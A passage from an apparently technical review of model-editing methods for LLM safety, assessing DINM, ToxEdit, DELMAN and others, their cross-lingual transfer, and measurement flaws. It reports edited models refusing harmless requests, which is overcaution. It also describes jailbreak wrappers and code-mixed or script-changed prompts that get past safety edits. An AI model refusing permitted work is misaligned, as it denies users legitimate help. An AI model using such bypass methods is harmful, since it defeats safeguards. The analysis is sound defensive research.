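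Choosing the best of 75 settings on 50 items also makes the chosen setting look better than it is. If the true failure rate is 20%, chance alone can move the measured rate by about 11 points either way, and the setting with the lowest measured rate probably benefited from chance. When the team later tested the chosen settings on 100 items, 60 from SafeEdit and 40 from another benchmark, the English results differed from those during tuning. Dong and colleagues take this as further evidence that the edits are fragile, but some of the difference could instead come from how they chose the settings, and some from the new source of prompts.

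The failure count is still a clear improvement on defence success, but it counts all repetition as failure, whether a model refuses properly and then repeats its last sentence or just writes "Car. Car. Car."

### The learning rates behind the 2024 results

Wang, Zhang and colleagues used the setting that produced so much repetition, ten steps at a learning rate of 0.0005, for their original DINM results on LLaMA2-7B-Chat. For Mistral-7B-v0.1 they also took ten steps, but at a learning rate of 0.00001, which is 50 times lower.

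The two papers report conflicting results for a learning rate of 0.00001. Dong and colleagues report that low learning rates did not meaningfully detoxify Mistral-7B, and 0.00001 was the lowest they tried. In the 2024 paper, DINM at that rate raised defence success from 41% to 95%.

DINM's suffix instruction can't explain the difference, because the edit reached 99% on the edited prompts without the suffix. The smaller sample is also an unlikely cause, since 50 items are enough to detect a jump of more than 50 points.

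The teams may have used different versions of the model. Dong and colleagues call theirs only Mistral-7B, which could mean the base model or one trained to follow instructions. Differences in the training code could also be a cause, since the same learning rate can produce much stronger or weaker edits with another optimiser or at another layer. The teams also used different safety classifiers, which may disagree about responses that neither refuse nor clearly help.

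The low rate did not prevent repetition in the original experiment. Wang, Zhang and colleagues printed five responses from Mistral after one DINM edit, and four of them repeat themselves. The response to the edited prompt, about selling stolen art, only repeats a warning that such sales are illegal and can have severe consequences. It never refuses, but the paper marks it as safe. The paper lists sentence repetition among DINM's limitations but does not adjust its safety scores for it.

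This repetition is milder than the "car" example. The other three looping responses start with a normal refusal, and they may loop because Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model, hasn't learned to stop. The 600-token output limit left plenty of room for a short refusal to repeat. A user would find the repetition annoying but still wouldn't get the harmful answer.

The 2024 average of 96.84% for Mistral on new prompts may therefore be a fair estimate of how often the model withheld harmful content, but the rate of proper refusals could be far lower. The average of 86.74% for LLaMA2 is also best treated as an upper limit on proper refusals. Dong and colleagues did not name Llama2-7B among the worst models at that setting, but they counted fewer failures at a learning rate five times lower.

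Running a repetition detector on the original responses would settle much of this without any new edits. The results should give separate figures for proper refusals, repetitive refusals, other broken text and harmful answers.

### Several edits to one model

A setting that works for one edit may not work for several. When Dong and colleagues made ten DINM edits in sequence, only Llama2-7B improved steadily, and even Qwen2-7B, the most reliable model in the single-edit tests, eventually got worse.

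Dong and colleagues used only ten prompts in one random order, so a single response changes the result by ten percentage points. They argue that one bad order is enough to show a weakness, because a robust method shouldn't depend on the order of its edits. This is a fair argument against relying on repeated edits, but we can't estimate from one order how often a series of edits would go wrong. They also note that a model can start repeating itself after the first edit, depending on which prompt comes first.

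DINM's penalty term may do little to prevent gradual damage. If it always compares the model with the one left by the previous edit, ten small changes can add up to a large one even though each receives only a small penalty. Comparing the model with the original after every edit would be a simple test of this explanation.

DELMAN's four consecutive edits did not undo one another, but Wang, Weng and colleagues tested them only on Llama2-7B, the only model that improved steadily under DINM. Each DELMAN edit also used a whole category of harmful questions, while each DINM edit used a single prompt. So the two tests don't show that DELMAN would avoid the problems DINM had on other models.

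DELMAN may hold up better because each edit corrects only the gap between the desired value and the current one. If an earlier edit has already produced nearly the right value for a word, the next edit changes little, whereas DINM takes its ten training steps regardless.

Neither DELMAN's tests nor EVA's included a check for repetition, so some of their blocked attacks could be broken output. Their MT-Bench scores make a general breakdown unlikely, though, because a model stuck in loops could not score so well. In tests by Wang, Qiu and colleagues, EVA's text edit lowered the score from 7.93 to 7.35 on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, from 7.79 to 7.44 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 8.82 to 8.48 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The output might still break down only when an edited word appears, which MT-Bench would rarely reveal, so a sample of the blocked responses is worth checking by hand.

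### Refusals of harmless requests

Counting failures does not reveal when a model refuses everything. A fluent refusal is neither unsafe nor repetitive, so a model that did this would have no failures.

DINM's developers themselves saw edited models refuse the question about the International Criminal Court. *Adaptive Detoxification* gives further examples. After a DINM edit, LLaMA2-7B-Chat called a question about the differences between Python and JavaScript unreasonable and declined to answer. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct refused to suggest food for someone who was ill, then apologised in a loop.

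The original tests of general ability showed little of how serious the damage was. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that DINM lowered scores on general knowledge questions from 55.15 to 53.37 on LLaMA2 and from 51.24 to 47.53 on Mistral. But they ran these tests on models edited with one particular instance, so the scores do not show how much the damage varied across the 1,350 edits.

Even without an edit, adding the suffix to Mistral lowered its knowledge score to 40.82, below the edited model's score. A suffix that explicitly told the model to refuse unsafe requests made the edited Mistral even safer, but reduced its average general performance by a further 11%.

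Conventional training did much more damage to Mistral. After DPO, 92% of its responses were safe when both the question and the wrapper were new, but its knowledge score had fallen from 51 to 6. After supervised fine-tuning, the figures were 82% and 10. The paper doesn't establish whether these models refused the knowledge questions or failed in some other way. Either way, their safety scores are weak evidence that they had learned to tell harmful questions from harmless ones.

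### How ToxEdit decides when to apply an edit

ToxEdit, the method introduced in *Adaptive Detoxification*, is meant to prevent over-refusal by using the edited weights only when a linear classifier labels a prompt harmful. The researchers train a classifier at each layer on 4,000 harmful prompts, some plain and some wrapped, and 2,000 harmless ones. They keep the classifier that best separates the two groups.

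Next, they copy the output matrix $W$ of the feed-forward block in that layer. They train the copy, $W^{*}$, for ten steps to make a refusal likely after one harmful prompt. When the model receives a new prompt, the classifier decides which matrix processes the key $k$:

$$v = \begin{cases} Wk & \text{if the classifier finds the prompt harmless} \\ W^{*}k & \text{if it finds the prompt harmful} \end{cases}$$

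ToxEdit's training has no penalty for changing answers to harmless prompts, because those prompts are supposed to bypass the edited copy. The method is therefore partly a safety edit and partly a filter built into the model.

To measure over-refusal, the researchers added a test called defence locality to SafeEdit. They gave harmless requests to the model before and after editing, and used a separate language model to score how similar the two responses were in meaning. A score near 100 means the edit hardly changed the meaning of the responses.

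They also measured fluency on harmless requests, using the entropy of the phrases in a response:

$$H = -\sum_{k} P(k)\log_2 P(k)$$

Here $P(k)$ is phrase $k$'s share of all the phrases in the response. If a response contained $m$ different phrases equally often, the score would be $\log_2 m$. A score of 7.89 corresponds to about 240 equally common phrases, and a score of 1.20 to two or three.

The table compares these scores with the average share of safe responses over SafeEdit's four generalization tests.

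| Model and edit | Safe responses (%) | Similarity on harmless requests | Fluency on harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, unedited | 32.97 | – | 7.89 |
| FT-L | 90.57 | 64.65 | 6.42 |
| DINM | 99.40 | 3.92 | 1.20 |
| ToxEdit | 98.55 | 95.36 | 8.07 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, unedited | 43.51 | – | 7.66 |
| FT-L | 68.12 | 76.01 | 7.32 |
| DINM | 86.74 | 13.55 | 3.43 |
| ToxEdit | 98.46 | 98.02 | 7.56 |
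| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, unedited | 20.63 | – | 7.41 |
| FT-L | 19.75 | 95.40 | 7.52 |
| DINM | 73.95 | 66.16 | 6.69 |
| ToxEdit | 97.76 | 94.62 | 7.22 |

The highest generalization score in the table, DINM's 99.40% on LLaMA3, comes with the worst results on harmless requests. Most of the edited model's responses to these requests must have been loops or nearly empty, because their fluency score was 1.20 and even a 20-word refusal with no repeated phrases would score above 4. The broken output also helps to explain why the edit seemed to work better on unseen prompts than on the edited one, even though the model had probably not learned much about harm that it could transfer.

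DINM's other results fit the same pattern. The safer it made a model on new harmful prompts, the more it changed the model's responses to harmless requests. With only three models, this could be a coincidence, but one would expect it if much of the apparent transfer came from refusals and broken output.

The similarity score is not enough by itself either. FT-L scored 95.40 on Mistral but did not make the model any safer on new prompts. An edit that does nothing would get a perfect similarity score, so both kinds of test are necessary.

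General knowledge tests again did not show the damage. The DINM edit that left LLaMA3 with a similarity score of 3.92 lowered its general knowledge score only from 64.83 to 62.98. This may be because the questions need only a few words, so a model that gives the right answer and then loops might not lose points. The tests may also not have measured the edits properly. Mistral scored exactly 59.57 after each of three different editing methods, which is unlikely if each had changed the model differently.

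### What the classifier contributes

When the researchers removed ToxEdit's classifier on LLaMA3, so that every prompt went through the edited copy, the average generalization score rose from 98.55% to 99.29%. But similarity on harmless requests fell from 95.36 to 6.71, and fluency fell from 8.07 to 2.47.

So ToxEdit's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones came entirely from the classifier, not the edited matrix. Even so, ToxEdit scored higher on SafeEdit's safety tests when the researchers removed the classifier. ToxEdit's high scores are good evidence that a classifier trained on thousands of prompts can recognise new harmful ones, but not that an edit made from one prompt can.

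These figures also allow a rough estimate of how often the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose harmless requests that go through the original matrix get exactly the same responses as before, while the rest have an average similarity of 6.71. If a share $m$ goes through the edited copy by mistake, then

$$\text{similarity} = 100(1-m) + 6.71m$$

A score of 95.36 puts $m$ at about 5%. Random variation between responses would also lower the score, so the true share could be smaller.

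The share of mistakes depends heavily on the training data. *Adaptive Detoxification* also reports results for a version trained on 500 harmful prompts from other datasets and 500 harmless ones written by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Its protection was still close to 100%, but its similarity score was only about 65. By the same calculation, it would have sent more than a third of harmless requests through the edited copy. The paper concludes that ToxEdit doesn't depend strongly on its training data. That is true for blocking harmful prompts but not for answering harmless ones.

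Even ToxEdit's refusals may include some pseudo-detoxification. Its responses to harmful prompts come from the edited copy of the matrix, which produced very repetitive output on harmless requests. The original SafeEdit benchmark measured fluency on harmful prompts, but ToxEdit measured it on harmless ones, where most responses come from the original matrix. The refusals printed as examples are fluent, though the ToxEdit paper reports that the method still repeats sentences in some cases.

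The harmless requests printed in the paper are all plain questions, as with DINM and Safe Unlearning. The wrapped prompts in the classifier's training data were all harmful, so the classifier may have learned to treat a wrapper as a sign of harm.

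## The same edits tested in nine languages

A safety edit made in English can also protect a model in other languages, but in the widest test so far it did so reliably only with the DINM method on Qwen2-7B. Dong and colleagues edited six models with DINM and FT-M and tested them in nine languages. On the other five models, DINM's effect was much weaker outside English, especially in Bengali and Hindi, even when the edit and the test were in the same language.

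Unsafe responses to Chinese prompts fell by half when the team edited Qwen2-7B with FT-M in English but hardly changed when they made the edit in Chinese, the reverse of what they had reason to expect.

### The hypothesis from factual editing

The nine-language test examines whether an edit mainly affects the language used to make it, a hypothesis that comes from research on editing facts. In *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023) used ROME to give Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-7B new facts in English, then asked about them in English and Chinese. The model gave exactly the right answer to 87.85% of rephrased English questions but only 6.75% of the Chinese ones. F1, a more lenient score that measures overlap with the correct answer, was 94.58 in English and 26.65 in Chinese. Even the Chinese F1 score overstates how well the edit carried over, because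 MEND, another editing method, scored 17.08 in Chinese without producing a single exact answer.

With IKE, a method that puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, the model answered 69.72% of the Chinese questions exactly. So its Chinese was good enough to use new facts, and the problem was how well the weight change carried over to Chinese.

*CLM-Bench* (2026) offers a geometric explanation. The edits for the same fact in two languages pointed in almost unrelated directions, so an edit in one language did very little in the other. Editing in both languages at once gave almost exactly the sum of the two individual edits, as if the model stored the fact separately for each language.

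Refusals might behave differently, since a model could use much the same mechanism to refuse in every language. Dong and colleagues did not assume this, pointing out that research on representations shared between languages mostly concerns broad changes in behaviour, whereas an edit targets something specific.

### How mSafeEdit works

The team's dataset, mSafeEdit, has 100 items, 60 from SafeEdit and 40 from LinguaSafe, a multilingual safety benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash translated them into Spanish, French, Chinese, Bengali, Hindi, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese. The items have the same parts as SafeEdit's, including the extra prompts for the four generalization tests. The team used GPT-4o to check the translations for grammatical errors and to translate the attacks back into English, then compared the English versions with the originals by hand. They report no errors and no changes in meaning.

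The dataset supports two tests. In the same-language test, the team edits the model with, for example, the Hindi version of an item and tests it in Hindi. In the cross-lingual test, they edit with the English version and test with the Hindi one. The main cross-lingual score is for a translation of the prompt used for the edit, so only the language changes. A good score does not show that the edit would block a new question in Hindi, which the generalization tests measure separately.

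The same-language test is also a control. If an edit made in Hindi doesn't work in Hindi, an English edit's failure in Hindi may have little to do with transfer between languages.

### Results by model and method

Both tests counted failures, meaning unsafe or repetitive responses, and the team also reported safety on the generalization prompts. The overall pattern was:

| Edit | Same language | Edited in English, tested in others |
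| --- | --- | --- |
| DINM on Qwen2-7B | Consistently effective | Kept more of its effect than any other combination |
| DINM on the other five models | Much weaker, especially in Bengali and Hindi; some languages became less safe on Ministral | Mostly did not carry over |
| FT-M on all six models | Generally weaker than DINM; less safe in several settings | Little sign of transfer |

The strength of the edits may explain some of this. The team chose the settings on English prompts and used them for every language, and Mistral-7B's very weak DINM edits may not have done much in any of them. But Qwen3-8B's settings were much stronger than Mistral-7B's and the same as Qwen2-7B's, and its edits still did not hold up across languages, so a strong edit isn't enough.

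Some of the increases in unsafe responses after editing could be due to chance. With 100 prompts and about half the responses unsafe, the 95% margin of error on a before-and-after difference is about 14 percentage points, if we treat the two sets of responses as independent. The test also covers 108 combinations of model, method and language, so a few increases would be likely even if the edits did nothing. A fall from over 80 unsafe responses to fewer than ten, as on Qwen2-7B, is far too large to be due to chance.

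### The Chinese results for Qwen2-7B

Two native Chinese speakers fluent in English checked some of the responses from Qwen2-7B. The table gives the number of unsafe responses out of 100, first according to Gemini and then the annotators.

| Method | Edited in | Tested in | Gemini: before → after | Annotators: before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINM | English | English | 84 → 7 | 88 → 3 |
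| DINM | Chinese | Chinese | 86 → 5 | 90 → 3 |
| DINM | English | Chinese | 86 → 3 | 90 → 2 |
| FT-M | English | English | 84 → 31 | 88 → 29 |
| FT-M | Chinese | Chinese | 86 → 82 | 90 → 82 |
| FT-M | English | Chinese | 86 → 41 | 90 → 41 |

Edits made in English also worked in Chinese. With DINM, the English edit worked about as well there as the Chinese one. With FT-M, the English edit removed 52% of the unsafe Chinese responses, as classified by Gemini, while the Chinese edit removed 5%.

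The 41-point gap between the two FT-M edits has a 95% margin of about 12 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The Chinese FT-M edit's improvement of 4 points has a margin of 10, which means it may have had no effect at all. DINM's scores of 5 and 3 are too close to rank. The English FT-M edit left ten more unsafe responses in Chinese than in English, but the margin there is 13 points, so we can't be sure that it lost anything in crossing between languages. (The tests share the same 100 items, and a comparison item by item could narrow these margins.)

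One possible reason the Chinese FT-M edit failed is its settings, which the team had tuned on English prompts. Six steps at a low learning rate may have been enough to make the model likely to refuse in English but not in Chinese. Safety training is often mostly in English, so the model may have had a stronger tendency to refuse in English before the edit. It would help to know which language the edited model refused in, since an English refusal of a Chinese prompt also counts as safe.

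A fairer comparison would train each edit until it worked equally well in its own language. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) do this for unlearned facts in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*. They stop training once the model has lost about 95% of its access to the facts in the language used for unlearning, then test the other languages. The same rule applied to FT-M would show whether a Chinese edit that works in Chinese also works in English. Dong and colleagues tested transfer only from English to other languages.

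Broken output could also explain part of the English FT-M edit's success in Chinese. The team concludes that FT-M shows little sign of cross-lingual transfer, which is hard to reconcile with the drop in unsafe responses from 86 to 41. But the table counts only unsafe responses, while the team's main measure also counts repetition, and Qwen2-7B did repeat itself after FT-M edits. Some of the 45 responses that stopped being unsafe may have become repetitive text, which annotators looking for harmful content would have no reason to mark as unsafe.

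DINM caused no noticeable repetition on Qwen2-7B in the English tests, so its Chinese result seems more reliable. But part of the effect may come from DINM's suffix, which a model that reads both languages could follow whichever language the question is in. Testing the unedited model in Chinese with the suffix would show how much of the fall from 86 to 3 comes from the edit to the weights.

Human annotators agreed with Gemini on 95 to 98% of responses in English and Chinese, which supports its judgements in those languages. But when unsafe responses are rare, agreement can be high even if Gemini misses many of them. For the English DINM edit tested in Chinese, the totals and the 97% agreement imply that Gemini caught only one of the two responses the annotators considered unsafe, and flagged two others they considered safe. No one checked its judgements in Bengali or Hindi, where the edits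 did worst and an automatic judge may be less reliable.

### What translated prompts can measure

Translation can change how an attack works while leaving its meaning almost intact. One of the team's printed examples ends with the unfinished opening of a compliant answer. The sentence remains unfinished in Chinese, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese, but the translator completed it in Spanish, French, Hindi and Bengali, which leaves less for the model to continue. The Bengali version also has a grammatical error in its first sentence, although GPT-4o reported none. A back-translation check can easily miss such changes because a capable translator tends to correct them.

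Small changes in a translation's wording can have a large effect on how often a harmful prompt succeeds. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated 385 harmful requests from AdvBench and tested them on three unedited models. They then made a second version of each prompt by translating it back into English and then into the target language again. With the second version, the success rate rose from 15% to 48% in Hindi on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 14% to 51% in Korean on Aya-Expanse-8B. Because the language stayed the same, gaps of this size between two languages in a translated test set could come partly from the translations.

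The unedited model's score also varies between languages. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested six models in ten languages. When asked plainly, the models were safer in high-resource languages (those with plenty of training text), but they were more vulnerable to jailbreaks in those languages. How well simple defences worked also depended on the language and the model. A jailbreak wrapper may work only if the model understands the language well, so a model that reads Bengali poorly could seem safer in Bengali before any edit.

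Researchers also disagree on which languages are low-resource. Dong and colleagues count Vietnamese, Thai, Hindi and Bengali as low-resource, while Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, class Vietnamese as high-resource and Thai as medium. Results for individual languages are therefore more useful than averages across these groups.

### Other weight edits tested outside English

Two other groups have tested small weight changes in many languages, and both found weaknesses in Bengali. Their methods need more data than a one-prompt edit. They also use examples from the languages they are meant to protect, so the results don't show whether an edit made with English alone would carry over to other languages.

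Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, try to make a harmful request in another language produce the same internal activity as its English equivalent. They first find "safety neurons", feed-forward units that respond differently to harmful and harmless questions. They then change the weights leading into those units. Let $X$ hold the inputs from harmful prompts in other languages, $X_{safe}$ the inputs from harmless ones, and $D$ the gap between the current activity and the English pattern. The change $\Delta W$ minimises

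$$\lVert X\Delta W - D\rVert^2 + \gamma\lVert X_{safe}\Delta W\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2$$

with a limit on its rank. The first term closes the gap to English, the second protects harmless requests, and the third keeps the change small. Like DELMAN's edit, this one has an exact solution and needs no gradual training. But DELMAN attaches a new value to existing keys, while this method changes how the model computes the keys.

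The team tested seven models with 313 plain harmful questions in each of eight languages. These are the numbers of unsafe responses before and after the edit for four of the models:

| Model | English | Japanese | Bengali | Hebrew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 → 3 | 39 → 9 | 98 → 60 | 48 → 24 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 → 17 | 56 → 14 | 182 → 152 | 118 → 81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 → 4 | 79 → 34 | 110 → 65 | 39 → 46 |
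| Llama-3.2-1B | 6 → 0 | 149 → 81 | 179 → 144 | 109 → 115 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the edit removed 81% of unsafe responses in English but only 39% in Bengali. The increases in Hebrew on the two Llama models are small enough to be due to chance, but they rule out an improvement like the one in Japanese. Liang and colleagues found that the safety neurons of high-resource languages overlapped more with one another than with those of low-resource languages. This fits the weaker results in Bengali but doesn't show that the difference in overlap caused them.

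In *Soteria*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) first trained a copy of the model to give harmful answers. They then subtracted the resulting weight change from the original model, but only in the attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that matter most for a given language. This altered about 3% of the weights. They also made a single edit for all 12 of their languages, using heads that ranked highly in at least three-quarters of those languages.

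On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the single edit cut attack success from 43% to 26% in English and from 51% to 20% in Chinese, but only from 34% to 32% in Bengali. Attack success in Hindi fell from 54% to 22%, so safety edits do not always work poorly in that language. On Phi-3.5-mini, tested with Banerjee and colleagues' own dataset, attack success rose in five languages, with the largest increase in Thai, from 5% to 16%. With 250 prompts per language, the margin of error on the Thai increase is about five points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. The results on Phi-3.5-mini contradict the researchers' claim that the single edit consistently lowers attack success in every language.

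*Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that safety in other languages depends on parts of the model that English also uses. Disabling the attention neurons that contribute to refusals in both English and another language raised attack success in the other languages by 6 to 12 points on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, compared with at most 3 points for random neurons. An English edit that strengthened such shared parts should therefore also help in other languages. But disabling all of each language's safety neurons raised attack success by 26 to 37 points on average, English included, so the shared neurons seem to be only part of the explanation.

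Conventional training, like small edits, can give poor results in languages the model handles badly. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on refusals in English, Chinese and Korean, then tested it with translated HarmBench questions. In languages outside the training data, ordinary fine-tuning lowered attack success from 52% to 16% for Bengali but only from 86% to 67% for Swahili.

### Prompts that mix languages or scripts

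Nobody appears to have tested a safety edit on prompts that mix languages. mSafeEdit translates the whole prompt, so the question and the wrapper change language together. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) notes that multilingual benchmarks usually work this way, so their results can't show which part of the prompt matters. A test of an edited model could translate only the question or only the wrapper. If an English edit failed when only the wrapper was in Hindi but still worked when only the question was, the refusal would depend on the wrapper being in English.

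Prompts that mix languages would be an especially hard test for edits like DELMAN's, because they can leave out the English words those edits depend on. In one test, Ifebi and colleagues kept the prompt in English but translated the words that made it harmful. Unedited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed to refuse 82% of these prompts when those words were in Yoruba and 85% when they were in Zulu. These figures probably overstate the danger, because the researchers counted every response other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the model had misunderstood the request.

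*Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025) found that mixing languages throughout a question made models much more vulnerable than translating only its most toxic words did. In fully mixed questions, harmful words had less influence on the model's response. A word-based edit could therefore fail even when the edited word remains in English, because the later layers may give that word too little weight.

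Changing the script may be enough to get around an edit. Skow and colleagues had models unlearn facts using Hindi questions written in Latin letters. In one case, the probability of the correct answer to such a question fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. When they asked the same question in the usual Hindi script, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. Only the script differed, so the unlearning depended largely on how the words were written.

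Their larger test covered 174 combinations of language and script. With RMU, an unlearning method that alters a model's internal representations, the model lost at least 90% of its access to the facts in only 18% of the other languages, and in the worst case it kept about three-quarters. Russian and Chinese were consistently among the difficult cases, so plenty of training text in a language does not guarantee that a change made in another language will carry over to it. These tests concern facts, and refusals may carry over better, as Qwen2-7B's did in Chinese. An easy first check for safety edits would be to rewrite mSafeEdit's Hindi prompts in Latin letters and run them on the models that Dong and colleagues edited in Hindi.

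## English-only safety tuning tested in other languages

Training on English examples alone can make a model safer in many other languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024), Li, Yong and Bach trained mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, to prefer harmless English text to toxic English text. They then tested it on toxic prompts in 17 languages, generating 25 continuations of each prompt. The training reduced the average share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 46.8% to 3.9%.

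Most of the English edits that Dong and colleagues tested did not carry over to other languages nearly as well as Li, Yong and Bach's did. Li, Yong and Bach also looked inside the model for the cause of transfer, so comparing the two results helps explain when transfer should happen.

### Toxicity training tested in 17 languages

The team trained with DPO on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They tested on about 1,000 prompts per language, which professionals had translated from English or written to reflect the local culture. Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored the toxicity of the generated continuations.

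| Model | Weights trained | Prompts with a toxic continuation (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| mGPT-1.3B | all | 46.8 → 3.9 |
| BLOOM-1.7B | all | 45.6 → 6.3 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | small added matrices | 49.2 → 14.5 |
| Llama2-7B | small added matrices | 55.5 → 21.4 |
| Llama3-8B | small added matrices | 64.2 → 20.1 |
| Aya-23-8B | small added matrices | 56.8 → 23.2 |

The four larger models improved less, probably because the team trained under 2% of their parameters. BLOOM-1.7B also stayed more toxic when the team trained only a similarly small share of its parameters.

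The improvement doesn't seem to come mainly from the models producing broken text. Their continuations became somewhat less fluent, and the larger models' continuations also became less varied, but BLOOM-7.1B's scores on three general tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese all changed by less than a point.

### Neurons that respond to several languages

Li, Yong and Bach explain the transfer through individual neurons in mGPT's feed-forward blocks. They use "key" and "value" as Geva and colleagues originally did, with each neuron having its own key and value vectors. Edits such as DELMAN instead treat the vector $k$ of all the neuron activations in one block as a single key. Two prompts that activate the same neurons therefore also have similar keys in DELMAN's sense.

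To find neurons that produce toxic text, the team trained a linear classifier on English comments and picked the 100 value vectors closest to its "toxic" direction. Of the corresponding neurons, 36 were active on average while the model continued toxic English prompts. The team then checked which words each of those 36 value vectors made more likely. One made sexual words more likely in English, Spanish, Russian and other languages, and another did the same for words about corruption and propaganda in several languages.

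The same neurons also responded to toxic prompts in many of the 17 languages. After the English training, their average activation was lower in every language. According to the team, the training carried over because it suppressed neurons that the languages share.

A causal test supports part of this account. Lowering the activations of the 36 neurons (out of 196,608), without any training, cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising the activations of four neurons linked to sexual content made the model continue "I want to" obscenely in English, Chinese, French and Spanish.

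However, the test shows that these neurons can control toxicity in many languages, not that DPO works mainly through them. The researchers chose how far to lower the activations, and DPO may have lowered them by less. They also found no theme in the words promoted by 16 of the 36 value vectors, some of which only promote word endings.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* traced most of DPO's effect to small shifts in activation across all feed-forward neurons, not just the toxic ones. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the output away from toxicity, and the rest moved it towards toxicity. Copying only the shifts away from toxicity into the original Llama-3.1-8B lowered its toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.278, close to the 0.241 achieved with DPO. These tests used English prompts, so they don't show whether the shifts carry over to other languages.

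### Sentence retrieval as a predictor

If shared neurons cause the transfer, English training should work best in languages that the model represents similarly to English. Li, Yong and Bach tested this with 200 toxic prompts and their translations. At each layer of mGPT, they took the vector for a translated prompt and checked whether the most similar English vector belonged to the same prompt. They averaged the share of correct matches over all layers to get each language's retrieval accuracy.

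Languages with higher retrieval accuracy had larger percentage reductions in toxicity. The correlation was 0.73 on mGPT, 0.59 on BLOOM-1.7B, 0.66 on BLOOM-7.1B and 0.78 on Llama2-7B. With only about 17 languages, the 95% interval for the mGPT correlation runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.9, so retrieval accuracy is a useful but imprecise predictor.

The cause is also uncertain. Spanish, Dutch and other Romance and Germanic languages did best on both measures, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest reductions and the least text in mGPT's training data. Retrieval accuracy might just reflect how much text the model had seen in a language or how closely the language is related to English.

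Outside safety research, *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) tested how well models learn a task from prompt examples in one language and apply it to questions in another. Performance correlated much more strongly with the similarity of the model's internal representations of the two languages than with linguistic similarity.

### From toxic text to harmful requests

The toxicity result doesn't imply that a one-prompt edit will transfer as well. The DPO training used thousands of pairs and, in the two smallest models, could change every weight. A rule tied to the wording of one prompt would not satisfy the training objective across so many examples.

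Refusing a harmful request also differs from avoiding toxic text, because the model has to recognise what the user wants. It can avoid toxic text by changing the subject or choosing milder words. Li, Yong and Bach note that earlier studies found little transfer between languages when models learned to refuse malicious instructions.

More recently, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, found that refusals also transfer a great deal across languages. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had altered to stop refusing. They ran DPO on 2,889 harmful English questions, each with a refusal as the preferred response and a harmful answer as the rejected one. They tested the models on 1,400 other questions in each of 12 European languages. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, before and after the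 English-only training.

| Test language | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 73.5 → 0.4 | 76.2 → 0.2 |
| Polish | 79.0 → 2.0 | 88.9 → 2.1 |
| Latvian | 53.9 → 6.2 | 57.3 → 7.5 |
| Slovak | 62.1 → 3.6 | 72.1 → 13.5 |
| Slovenian | 58.2 → 2.1 | 73.3 → 19.8 |
| Average of the 11 languages other than English | 58.0 → 2.7 | 66.7 → 5.6 |

The team concludes that English-only training is not enough to make a model safe in other languages. The 70B results support this, since training on all 12 languages lowered the overall average to 0.5%. On the 8B model, though, English-only training did slightly better than training on all 12 (2.5% against 3.5%).

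The safety training may have carried over well in the smaller model partly because the model switched to English. After the English-only training, the share of its responses in the language of the question dropped by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. An English refusal still withholds the harmful content, but the switch suggests that the model learned to respond to harmful questions in English more than it learned to refuse in each language. The 70B model nearly always replied in the language of the question.

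Some of the transfer could also come from earlier safety training that survived the removal of refusals. This can't fully explain the 8B model's result, because the standard Llama 3.1 8B, with its refusals intact, gave harmful answers to 33.7% of the Slovenian questions, compared with 2.1% after the English-only training.

The team also trained the 8B model separately on each of the other 11 languages. In seven of them, English training worked better than training in the language itself. For example, attacks using Latvian questions succeeded 6.2% of the time after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. Dong and colleagues similarly found that an English FT-M edit protected Qwen2-7B in Chinese better than a Chinese edit did.

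Transfer in the opposite direction was much weaker. After training in Latvian, 35% of attacks in English succeeded. The similarity between the two languages is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference. The strength of the refusal that the model learns in the training language must matter too.

### Refusal directions in 14 languages

Refusals in different languages seem to share something inside the model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one direction in a chat model's internal vectors largely controls whether it refuses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether this direction is the same in 14 languages, using models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. They calculated the direction separately in each language, as the difference between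 the average vectors for harmful and harmless prompts.

The refusal directions were roughly parallel across languages. The English, German, Chinese and Thai directions each influenced refusals in the other languages too. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B's internal vectors reduced harmful compliance to zero in most languages, but in Yoruba it fell only from 58% to 28%.

Models don't refuse equally well in every language, even if the direction is shared. The team attributes this to models separating harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly outside English. Harmful prompts that the model answered lay between the harmful and harmless groups, so they pushed it only weakly towards refusal.

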